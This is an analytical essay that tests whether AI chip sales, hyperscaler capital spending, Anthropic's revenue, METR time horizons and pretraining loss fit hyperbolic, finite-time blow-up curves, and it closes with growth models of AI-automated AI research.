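Epoch AI's *AI chip sales*, a database of quarterly estimates, counts chips in H100-equivalents. Nvidia's H100 was the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. The database weights other chips by how many 8-bit operations they can do per second, relative to the H100. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

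The computing power sold each quarter grew about sixfold a year in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The relative growth rate fell from 1.79 to 0.92 a year. Between the middle of 2023 and the middle of the later period, in spring 2025, quarterly sales rose nearly eightfold, so the exponent is

p = 1 + ln(0.92/1.79)/ln 7.7 = 0.67

This estimate gives no blow-up date, but it is as suspect as those from fitting training compute across its jump around 2010. If sales followed a power law with p = 0.67, growth would have kept falling after 2024, from about 3.8-fold a year at the start of that period to 1.9-fold in mid-2026. Epoch AI sees some signs of further slowing, but they are not statistically significant. They may also reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had not yet recorded any sales of its new Rubin chips in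 the quarter ending in July. A one-off surge in 2023 followed by ordinary exponential growth fits these facts at least as well as the power law does.

Sales by one manufacturer are much less steady. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the Google-designed chips that Broadcom shipped doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, a 16-fold annual rate. The number of chips rose by about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from a switch to a more powerful model. The growth rate also depends on the measure used. Over a recent year, the peak computing power of the world's AI chips grew 2.6-fold, while their capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold.

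Sales are additions to a stock. If S is the installed computing power and nobody retires old chips, sales per year are dS/dt, the left-hand side of the growth equation. Taking logarithms gives

ln(dS/dt) = ln k + p ln S

so p is the relative growth rate of sales divided by that of the stock.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 and that new installations were 2.7 times those of 2024. If the stock at the start of 2025 is set to 1, additions were 2 in 2025 and 0.74 in 2024, so the stock was 0.26 at the start of 2024. It therefore grew 3.9-fold in 2024 and threefold in 2025, which gives an exponent of about 0.8.

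A single break in sales growth would produce almost the same numbers. Suppose sales grew sixfold a year until the end of 2023 and 2.5-fold a year afterwards. The stock would then grow 3.9-fold in 2024, 2.9-fold in 2025 and ever closer to 2.5-fold after that. The slowdown is gradual because the stock still includes sales from before the break, and their share of the total takes time to shrink. A forecaster looking for a sudden change between two constant growth rates could find it in sales, but the stock would show a smooth deceleration.

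Starting from an earlier year reverses the result. An older Epoch AI series, which covers only Nvidia's chips, shows the stock growing 2.3-fold a year since 2019. Combining that rate with the tripling in 2025 would give an exponent above one, although the two estimates cover different chips.

In January 2026 Epoch AI reported that the total stock of global AI computing capacity was doubling every 7 months. In October it reported that sales of new capacity were doubling every 9 months. Because these figures measure different things, the longer doubling time does not by itself show a slowdown.

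### Capital spending by four companies

Chip performance per dollar has improved by about 49% a year since 2023, so if the computing power sold grows 2.5-fold a year, spending on chips grows about 1.7-fold. Epoch AI estimates that capital spending by the hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest cloud data centres, has similarly grown at a relatively steady 70% a year.

The annual reports of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft show combined capex of roughly $155 billion in both 2022 and 2023 and $250 billion in 2024, including equipment Microsoft acquires through finance leases. Tom's Hardware puts 2025 at about $410 billion, and plans Fortune listed in October 2026 add up to as much as $740 billion for 2026. Spending was flat in 2023, grew 61% in 2024 and 64% in 2025, and could grow 80% in 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) gave a lower figure for 2026 in April, with hyperscalers'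 AI capex approaching $700 billion.

The next table shows the growth equation fitted to these totals, with a separate fit for each 2026 figure. The first row treats 2022 to 2024 as a single interval because the equation uses the logarithm of growth, which is undefined when growth is zero.

| First year of data | Exponent, $740 billion in 2026 | Blow-up date | Exponent, $700 billion in 2026 | Blow-up date |
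|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.87 | late 2027 | 1.80 | early 2028 |
| 2023 | 1.21 | 2034 | 1.11 | 2042 |
| 2024 | 1.33 | 2031 | 1.15 | 2038 |

All six exponents are above one, but the blow-up dates range from 2027 to 2042. Dropping 2022 from the data delays the blow-up by at least six years. When the data start in 2023, a $40 billion difference in the companies' 2026 spending also shifts the date by at least six years, and 2026 isn't over yet. Each row uses at most three growth rates.

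Total capex was flat in 2023 for reasons that had little to do with AI. Amazon spent about $11 billion less than in 2022 because it cut back on warehouses. Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled in 2023, then grew about 70% a year, according to Epoch AI. Fitting the growth equation to those two rates gives an exponent of only 0.2 or 0.3. Total capex seems to accelerate over a period when growth in spending on AI chips slowed sharply.

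Combining AI spending with other capital spending can create this acceleration. Suppose companies spend a constant $100 billion a year on warehouses, offices and ordinary servers, plus $50 billion on AI that grows by 70% a year. The total grows by 23% in the first year, 32% in the second and 41in the third, although neither part's growth rate changes. The total's growth rate keeps rising towards 70% but never exceeds it. By 2026 most of the four companies' spending is probably on AI, so this effect should be fading. Axios points out that not all AI spending buys computing power, because some pays for maintenance, power contracts and data centres that will open later.

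The 2027 total will be a useful test. The fit that starts in 2023 and assumes $740 billion for 2026 requires about $1.4 trillion in 2027. In June, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) gave a figure of over $1 trillion for that year. If the total were only just above $1 trillion, growth would be about 35%, lower than in any year since 2023, and an exponent calculated from the last two growth rates would be negative. Epoch AI counted $140.6 billion for the last quarter of 2025 and $156.1 billion for the first quarter of 2026. Spending therefore grew 11% in a quarter, or about 50% a year, so the 80% growth planned for 2026 depends on faster spending later in the year.

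### Anthropic's revenue

Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster than any industry total, and in mid-2026 it looked like the strongest evidence of hyperbolic growth in the financial data on AI. The company filed in October to sell shares to the public and added third-quarter results on 2 November. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives the exact figures for the latest two quarters, the third quarter of 2025 and the first half of 2026.

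Revenue for the other quarters must be calculated by subtraction. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports $1.16 billion for the first half of 2025, and Fortune (2026) reports $787 million for the second quarter. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reports nearly $4.6 billion for all of 2025.

| Quarter | Revenue | Growth over the previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
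| First, 2025 | $0.37 billion | |
| Second, 2025 | $0.79 billion | 111% |
| Third, 2025 | $1.38 billion | 76% |
| Fourth, 2025 | $2.05 billion | 48% |
| First, 2026 | $4.73 billion | 131% |
| Second, 2026 | $11.56 billion | 144% |
| Third, 2026 | $16.96 billion | 47% |

Seven revenue figures give only six growth rates. The table below shows the result a forecaster would have got from the data to mid-2026, and how adding the third-quarter data changed it. Figures after ± are standard errors.

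| First quarter of data | Exponent, data to June 2026 | Blow-up date | Exponent, data to September 2026 | Blow-up date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, 2025 | 1.13 ± 0.18 | August 2028 | 0.95 ± 0.15 | none |
| Second, 2025 | 1.34 ± 0.21 | January 2027 | 1.01 ± 0.22 | about 2100 |
| Third, 2025 | 1.52 ± 0.32 | October 2026 | 1.00 ± 0.35 | none |
| First, 2026 | | | −0.32 | none |

Adding one more quarter of data removed every near date. The date of about 2100 means very little, since revising the revenue for late 2025 by half a percent would move it by decades. The last row uses only the two latest growth rates, 144% and 47%, and its exponent is below zero, which would mean that Anthropic adds fewer dollars per quarter as it grows. Revenue did rise by less in the third quarter ($5.4 billion) than in the second ($6.8 billion), but two growth rates are far too few to establish a trend.

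The June fits also predicted third-quarter revenue of $28 billion, $43 billion or $90 billion, depending on the starting quarter. An exponential through the first and last of the same figures predicts $23 billion. Actual revenue was $17 billion, so the exponential was also too high, but by much less.

Six months earlier, the same method would have led to the opposite conclusion. Growth fell in every quarter of 2025, and the three rates for that year give an exponent of 0.44 with a standard error of 0.09, which looks like a precise estimate of subexponential growth. Epoch AI also noticed the slowdown, and estimated Anthropic's growth at sevenfold a year since July 2025, compared with tenfold over the longer period since it reached $1 billion in annualised revenue. Then revenue more than doubled in each of the next two quarters. With the same starting quarter, the exponent went from 0.44 to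 1.13 to 0.95 in nine months. The standard errors are of little use because they assume that a straight line is the right model and that deviations from it are independent from one quarter to the next.

Many people instead watched the revenue run rate, which scales recent revenue up to a full year. Anthropic's rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. Epoch AI noted that tripling in a quarter amounts to about 80-fold growth a year, and called this almost certainly unsustainable. Revenue for the whole quarter grew by 131%, which is equivalent to 28-fold growth a year. Fitting the run rate would therefore have given an even higher growth rate and, for any given exponent, an earlier predicted takeoff date.

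Price cuts explain only a little of the third-quarter slowdown. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that lower prices and discounts reduced revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million. Adding that back raises growth from 47% to 52%, but the exponent calculated from the last two growth rates is still negative.

### Growth that comes from a rising share

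A company can grow faster than its market only while its market share rises, and that share cannot exceed 100%. So if the market always stays below some exponential curve, no company in it can have a blow-up date, even if a power law fitted to a year or two of its revenue implies one.

A whole industry can also appear to accelerate when its fastest-growing company makes up a rising share of the total. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* adds up the revenue of the frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini. The total grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in the first months of 2026. Those three rates give an exponent of about 1.2 and a blow-up in early 2028. But OpenAI had been growing threefold to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total sped up largely because Anthropic became a bigger part of it.

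Fitting the sum of two steady exponentials can produce a finite takeoff date. Suppose one company starts with 90% of the revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with 10% and grows tenfold. Their combined revenue grows 4.2-fold in the first year, then 5.1-fold, 6.6-fold and 8.2-fold. Fitting the growth equation to those four rates gives p = 1.07 and a blow-up less than six years later, even though the combined revenue can never grow more than tenfold a year.

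Todd warned in the spring of 2026 that Anthropic, having caught up with OpenAI, might slow to the growth rate of the field as a whole. If it instead kept growing tenfold a year as the largest company, the industry's growth would accelerate. The third quarter's 47% growth is equivalent to 4.6-fold a year, much closer to OpenAI's past rate than to Anthropic's. This fits Todd's warning, but one quarter isn't enough to confirm it, and a shortage of computing power could also have slowed growth.

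There are good reasons to suspect a compute shortage. Todd doubted that growth could continue at its early-2026 pace because there wasn't enough compute to serve customers, and noted that chip rental prices had jumped 30% in four months after years of falling. Rijo reports that Anthropic spent $5.0 billion in the third quarter on compute under short-term commitments, which costs significantly more than under its long contracts. That was about half of its total compute spending.

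Revenue can also outgrow compute for a while if each dollar of compute brings in more revenue. According to Franzen's figures, Anthropic earned $0.50 for every dollar it spent on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2025 and $1.82 a year later. Its revenue grew 14-fold over that year because it spent 3.8 times as much on compute and earned 3.7 times as much per dollar spent. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue per dollar of compute was about $1.70. While that ratio is not rising, revenue can grow no faster than spending on compute, which Epoch AI says is increasing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI.

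Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running if installation takes three months. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how many five AI labs were using, with medians of 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.00 million for Meta's AI lab and 0.62 million for SpaceXAI. Together that is nearly 40% of the compute that was running. These estimates are very uncertain, especially for DeepMind and Meta's lab, because their parent companies also use chips for advertising, cloud customers and other work.

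OpenAI's own compute illustrates how weakly such estimates constrain an exponent. It grew 3.7-fold, from 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 386,000, and then 4.5-fold, to 1.74 million. Those two rates give an exponent of 1.09, but Epoch AI's 90% range for the last figure is 1.25 million to 2.19 million, which gives exponents from 0.91 to 1.18.

If a group of labs has a share s of the world's compute and grows at a relative rate g₁ while the world's stock grows at g₂, the labs would be using all of it after

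ln(1/s)/(g₁ − g₂)

years. Epoch AI's illustration starts with OpenAI and Anthropic at 20%, quadrupling each year while the world's stock triples. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five, and the formula puts 100% at 5.6 years. If the stock grew only 2.6-fold a year, as it did recently, the two labs would reach 80% in just over three years. All five labs together have a larger share already, so they would run out of room sooner.

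The same limit applies to training costs. They are growing 3.5-fold a year while hyperscaler capex grows 1.7-fold, so the largest training run's share of that spending roughly doubles each year. At these rates, the share would grow more than a thousandfold in ten years.

Once the leading labs use most of the world's chips, they can keep quadrupling their compute each year only if the industry's total compute quadruples too. Epoch AI calculates that capital spending would then have to more than double every year, even with better chips. If performance per dollar kept improving at its recent rate of 49% a year, spending would have to grow about 2.7-fold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, or about 1% of world output, it would exceed today's world output within five years. Epoch AI thinks growth on that scale would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up the economy dramatically.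 If spending levelled off instead, compute growth would slow but not stop, because the same budget would buy about 49% more computing power each year if chips kept improving at that rate.

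## Time horizons and pretraining loss

Training compute and spending no longer track AI's abilities closely. Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 2025. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had each used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, adds that, according to the company, better algorithms now drive most of the gains. A curve fitted to compute would miss these algorithmic gains, so some forecasters fit measures of capability instead.

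The best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures task length by timing skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. This puts very different models on one scale. The newsletter Understanding AI puts the time horizon at about two seconds for GPT-2 and about three hours for GPT-5, or 5,400 times as long. A time horizon has a natural zero and no ceiling, so it makes sense to ask what exponent it has.

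### Hyperbolas fitted to time horizons

A 2025 LessWrong post, *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates*, fitted the curve A/(t* − t)^q to METR's time horizons up to GPT-5. Even with q = 1, the hyperbola's mean squared error was a third of the exponential's, and higher values of q fit even better.

The comparison was unfair because the author had fitted the hyperbolas to the raw time horizons and the exponential to their logarithms, then measured both errors on the raw values. A reader called gjm found the mistake in the author's published code. When gjm fitted the exponential to the raw values too, its error fell from 1.29 to 0.107, compared with 0.209 for the hyperbola with q = 2. A hyperbola fitted to the logarithms did much worse than either exponential. The author agreed and put a correction at the top of the post.

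The original results already favored an exponential, because the error kept shrinking as q rose, and a hyperbola with a very large q is almost an exponential. The author capped q at 3 for two reasons that didn't come from the data. Powers of this kind in physics are usually close to 1, and the author thought an AI that could do month-long tasks should be only a few months away from doing tasks of any length. With q = 5, that gap is almost a year.

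The choice of q also determined the date. If a hyperbola matches the growth rate g at the end of the data, the time left is q/g, so each extra unit of q delays the blow-up by 1/g. The exponential that gjm fitted grows 6.3-fold a year, so 1/g is six and a half months. The dates in the post are 5.9 to 6.4 months apart. The predicted date therefore depended on the author's view of q and little more from the data than a recent growth rate.

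The table converts each q to an exponent p using p = 1 + 1/q, which gjm states backwards in an aside. The last column extends each curve to 20 November 2026, counting a month as 167 working hours.

| Curve | Exponent p | Blow-up date | Time horizon in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperbola, q = 1 | 2 | 6 November 2025 | past the date |
| Hyperbola, q = 2 | 1.5 | 6 May 2026 | past the date |
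| Hyperbola, q = 3 | 1.33 | 15 November 2026 | past the date |
| Hyperbola, q = 4 | 1.25 | 29 May 2027 | 330 hours |
| Hyperbola, q = 5 | 1.2 | 11 December 2027 | 120 hours |
| gjm's exponential | 1 | none | 24 hours |

The actual figure for public models is up to 27 hours, according to Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November. That is very close to the exponential's prediction, though probably partly by luck. METR has moved to harder tasks since 2025, and the level of a time horizon is uncertain anyway. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a systematic error in the human times could shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Even so, the hyperbola with q = 5 is too high by a factor of more than four.

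gjm advised against extending the exponential very far either. A double exponential looked almost identical over the same data and a sigmoid (an S-shaped curve that levels off) looked just as good, but one predicts much faster growth than the exponential and the other much slower.

### A Tuesday in 2034

Pedersen's *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (2026) is half a joke, with a countdown precise to the millisecond. Its method is still worth examining because Pedersen noticed a problem that more serious attempts have missed.

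Pedersen collected five series: scores on MMLU (a multiple-choice exam for language models), the number of tokens a dollar buys, the gaps between major releases, the share of code written by AI, and the number of research papers about "emergent" AI behaviour. Pedersen fitted each with a hyperbola of the form k/(t* − t) + c, which fixes the exponent at 2. The single date that best fitted all five series was always the latest date the search allowed. When the series were fitted separately, only the paper counts gave a finite best date, which was in 2034. The code series had only two data points, so the curve could fit it perfectly for any date.

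Pedersen concludes that machines are improving at a constant rate while human excitement about them accelerates. The fits don't support the second claim, because they compare the hyperbola only with a straight line, and an exponential also curves upwards. Fitting a hyperbola to a series that grows 40% a year for four years would give a best date about four years after the last observation, even though exponential growth never blows up. The number of papers may just be growing exponentially. Two of the other series, the exam scores and the share of code, can't exceed 100%, so they could never have blown up.

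### The change of pace in 2024

METR first estimated that time horizons double every seven months, or grow 3.3-fold a year. For models released since 2024, the LessWrong post *METR Time Horizons* reports a doubling time of about three and a half months, or tenfold growth a year. METR's latest figure is 3.6 months.

Treating the fall in doubling time from 7 months to 3.6 as continuous acceleration gives a blow-up date. If the break came at the start of 2024, time horizons grew about 500-fold between the midpoints of the two periods while their growth rate almost doubled. That gives an exponent of 1.11, and the fitted curve reaches infinity in late 2029. Keeping the same exponent but starting from the actual current growth rate moves the date to the end of 2030.

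With that exponent, though, growth should have kept speeding up after 2024. At 3.6 months per doubling, time horizons grew about eightfold between the end of 2025 and November 2026, which should have raised the growth rate by a quarter and cut the doubling time from 3.5 months to 2.8. But METR's new estimate is no shorter than the old one. This is only modest evidence against the hyperbola, since the two estimates may share some models and METR changed its tasks in between. The doubling time is less sensitive to the method of analysis than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler changed the analysis in several ways, and the doubling time always moved by less than 10%. One untested source of bias is who METR recruited. If it recruited stronger people for the harder tasks, their times would understate the length of those tasks, and the measured doubling time would be wrong.

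Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared how well eight curves, including a hyperbola, predicted four measures of capability. The researchers fitted each curve to early data, predicted the next six months, and repeated this as they added later models. On three of the measures, including METR's time horizon, the best predictions came from two separate straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The researchers used the logarithm of the time horizon, so the two lines amount to a piecewise exponential with a jump.

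That is a better test than comparing errors on the data used for the fit, but several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well on each measure, and Epoch AI declined to name a precise growth rate. The hyperbola in the test described the logarithm of the time horizon c, so it corresponds to c growing at a rate proportional to c (log c)², which reaches infinity on a finite date but isn't a power law. None of the eight curves was the power law that the LessWrong post had fitted.

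The fourth measure, based on an unusual set of coding problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools. The acceleration in the other measures was in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Automatic checking suits reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model is rewarded for success. The acceleration may therefore be limited to the kinds of work that companies were training for.

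### Whose trend changed

Epoch AI also looked for the date of the break. Its Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, and the best score began rising 90% faster in April 2024. METR's time horizon began growing 40% faster in October 2024.

The blogger nostalgebraist broke the index down by company in a recent comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI, which had introduced reasoning models and then led the field. The rate of improvement of Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. By then Anthropic was catching up with OpenAI, and it went on to take the lead. Each company sped up once, and the best models aren't improving at four times the original rate. Someone watching only the best score could easily mistake this for two accelerations in a row, which a hyperbola would predict. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic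 sped up because it made the same move to large-scale reinforcement learning, only later, though another possible explanation is that AI helped with the research.

The index also has an arbitrary zero, which affects any exponent fitted to it. Epoch AI set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. The best score was about 123 in the middle of the slower period and about 140 in the middle of the faster one. Fitting dc/dt = k c^p to those levels and the 90% acceleration gives an exponent of 4.8. Subtracting the same number of points from every model would leave their ranking unchanged but lower the exponent. Subtracting 100 points gives an exponent of 1.1. Subtracting 110 gives 0.75, and the fit no longer blows up in finite time.

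### OpenAI's loss since February 2026

The strongest recent sign of acceleration comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a large collection. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model predicts, as the average of −log(p), where p is the probability it gave to the text that came next. OpenAI reports this loss as log-perplexity.

Companies usually keep their loss figures secret. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the company's on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). The figures are for a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. Pachocki thinks most of what AI can do comes from this one process of prediction, and wants companies to use loss when they agree on safety limits. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. GPT-6.2 Astra scores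 0.761, and a model OpenAI had not released by November scores 0.732.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the released models. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. METR now puts the ratio between four and ten, depending on the fitting method.

Loss can't reach infinity, because it is falling towards a floor. Some text is unpredictable however good the model. To get a growth exponent from loss, a forecaster has to convert it into effective compute, usually with a scaling law:

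L = L∞ + (C₀/C)^α

Here L is the loss, L∞ is the floor, C is effective compute, and C₀ and α are constants. If effective compute grows at a relative rate g, then

dL/dt = −α g (L − L∞)

As loss approaches the floor, the same growth in effective compute reduces it by less and less. With steady exponential growth in effective compute, OpenAI's loss would therefore have fallen more slowly in 2026 than before. It fell about seven times faster, so if the scaling law held throughout, the growth rate of effective compute rose by more than a factor of seven.

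### Delayed gains and doubts about the measurement

In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) objects that the jump has a fairly ordinary explanation. gw points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then apply those improvements in several larger training runs, one after another, using computing power that had built up in the meantime. gw doesn't insist that this happened, only that METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

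The numbers support gw's explanation. By Epoch AI's dates, GPT-4 came a year after GPT-3.5, and loss fell by 0.08 between them. Over the next two years, up to the reasoning model o3, it fell by less than 0.01. The average fall from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra is about 0.05 a year, slower than in that first year. Much of the sevenfold acceleration therefore comes from comparing 2026 with a long stall. If gw is right, the rapid fall should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog. The unreleased model, at 0.732, does not show a slowdown yet.

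*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a different worry from Toby Ord, that the shape of the graph is a measurement artefact. OpenAI admits that the sample of code is small. It also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into pieces, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Longer pieces are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change could make the early trend look too flat. Mowshowitz doubts that the shape is an artefact. The tokenizer change, at least, can't explain why loss started falling quickly in 2026, because it happened in 2024.

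Anthropic published its own loss curve twelve days after OpenAI. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but stresses that it does not account for reinforcement learning. Each company measures loss on its own data, so only the shapes of the two curves are comparable. On Anthropic's data, loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or 0.020 a year. Released models then reached 0.237 by the autumn, a decline of 0.02 to 0.03 a year, so the trend barely changed.

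Anthropic's curve steepens if it includes the company's unreleased models. The latest, from November, has a loss of 0.225, which makes the fall since April about 0.043 a year, twice the earlier rate. But this exaggerates the acceleration, because only the newest models are dated before their release. Earlier models are dated by their public release, though Anthropic presumably had them in house for some time before that. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's had never stalled.

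### Loss and capability can part ways

If effective compute began growing seven times as fast, tests of finished models should show a break in the trend. Neither Epoch AI's index nor a similar one from METR shows one in early 2026. The next table gives OpenAI's losses beside the models' scores on Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch index, as 机器之心 reports them.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
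|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o and o3 have practically the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher because of reinforcement learning, a gain of about 24 points a year. The score rose by about 17 points a year over the 19 months from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra, which include the whole steep fall in loss. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss tends to set a lower bound on what a model can do, but no upper bound.

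Three METR researchers suggested a reason for the mismatch on 5 December. According to Techkoll, they think models also differ in how well they use the text they write while working on a problem. Progress in that skill can raise test scores while loss barely moves, and OpenAI's models have varied in how much they rely on this skill and how much on lower loss. The indices let models write as much as is useful, so they reflect both kinds of progress. The combined score could therefore rise steadily even if the main source of progress changed over time. This is a hypothesis from a METR note, and METR reviews its notes less thoroughly than its reports. It fits the table, where the early gains came with flat loss.

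### What exponent the break in loss implies

A forecaster who ignores all this and fits the growth equation to the two rates at which OpenAI's loss fell would need α and the floor, but OpenAI has published neither. The next table shows the results for four plausible combinations, using a loss of about 0.91 midway through the slow period and 0.82 midway through the fast one. The calculation of the time left starts from GPT-6.2 Astra and the rate of fall since February.

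| Floor L∞ | α | Exponent p | Time left before blow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 2.0 | 3 months |
| 0 | 0.1 | 3.0 | 3 months |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 1.4 | 2 months |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.9 | 2 months |

Changing α only raises effective compute to a different power, so it doesn't change the date. The blow-up comes in early 2027 in all four rows. By then, the loss would have reached its floor, and OpenAI's models would predict code as well as anything could.

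That date isn't credible, because two growth rates can't distinguish a power law from a single step, as with the jump in training compute around 2010. Here the step could come from a backlog that OpenAI has nearly used up. Only a growth rate that kept rising after the break would point to a power law. METR's own fit uses a straight line for the nine months since February, and the scattered releases in that period are too little data to show whether the slope changed.

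The fast fall in loss could matter a great deal even without a blow-up. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI would get from 0.761 to that range in five to six months at the recent rate, or in about three to four years at the rate before February. Which of those rates continues might matter more for forecasting takeoff than the exponent does.

### Measures that can reach infinity harmlessly

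Ord points out that a time horizon can become infinite, just as the mean time between failures can. An infinite METR time horizon would mean only that a model could do the kinds of tasks in METR's set with perfect reliability, however long they were.

A simple model shows how this could produce a hyperbola. Suppose an AI has a constant chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour of a task, written λ. It then completes a task of length T with probability e^(−λT), and its time horizon is

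H = ln 2/λ

If engineers reduce λ by the same amount every year, it reaches zero on a particular date and H grows in proportion to 1/(t* − t). That is exactly the growth equation with an exponent of 2. For a model that starts with a one-hour time horizon and loses its last source of error after four years, the figures are:

| Year | Success rate on one-hour tasks | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 hour |
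| 1 | 59% | 1 hour 20 minutes |
| 2 | 71% | 2 hours |
| 3 | 84% | 4 hours |
| 4 | 100% | infinite |

The time horizon in this example becomes infinite because its formula divides by an error rate that falls to zero. The engineers make steady progress, with no feedback loop to speed it up. A real model would probably still make errors at some small rate, so its time horizon would be long but finite.

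Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics. Early equations for a black hole had an infinity at its outer boundary, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from their choice of coordinates. Switching from time horizon to success rate removes the infinity in the time horizon. Taking logarithms doesn't, because the logarithm of a quantity that grows without bound also grows without bound.

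The 2025 hyperbolic fit's author made a similar point, and expected an AI with an infinite time horizon to be able to do any cognitive task of a professional software engineer, but not necessarily to make research breakthroughs. Ord thinks such a model might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning on the job. A time horizon measures the length of the tasks a model can manage, so it could also become infinite while each new generation of AI took as long to build as the last.

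## AI research that speeds up AI research

Automated AI research gives a reason for growth to keep accelerating, whereas a fitted curve can only show that it has accelerated. If AI systems do the research that improves AI systems, each improvement adds to the research workforce, and a growth equation can be derived from that feedback loop rather than fitted to past data. The equation's exponent depends on how much adding researchers speeds up research and how quickly good ideas get harder to find.

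### From research labour to an exponent

The derivation starts from an equation by Charles Jones, the economist whose account of ideas Kremer also used. In Ord's notation it is

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1 − β)

A is the quality of AI software, measured here by how much research a given chip can do. L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. λ is the return to having more researchers at once. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, and if it is lower, they partly duplicate each other's work. β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. (It equals 1 − φ in the notation of the section on world output.)

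As long as humans do the research, L doesn't depend on A. With a fixed number of researchers, the exponent is 1 − β, so growth is subexponential whenever ideas get harder to find.

Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, C. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L = CA. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

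dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

This is the growth equation with p = 1 + λ − β, and it has a blow-up date if λ is greater than β.

If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress 52% faster. Whether software quality blows up then depends on how much each doubling of it slows a team of fixed size. A 29% slowdown (β = 0.5) gives p = 1.1, and a 38% slowdown (β = 0.7) gives p = 0.9. If software quality were growing fivefold a year when AI took over the research, it would blow up after 6.2 years in the first case and never in the second.

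*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) gives a version of the argument without calculus. Suppose one AI writes one research paper a month, and two papers are enough to double its efficiency. After two months, the same hardware can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two AIs finish it in 1.5 months, and if each later doubling also takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. But if each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If the growth rate of efficiency is written as proportional to a power of efficiency, the exponent is 1.42 in the first case and 0.42 in the second.

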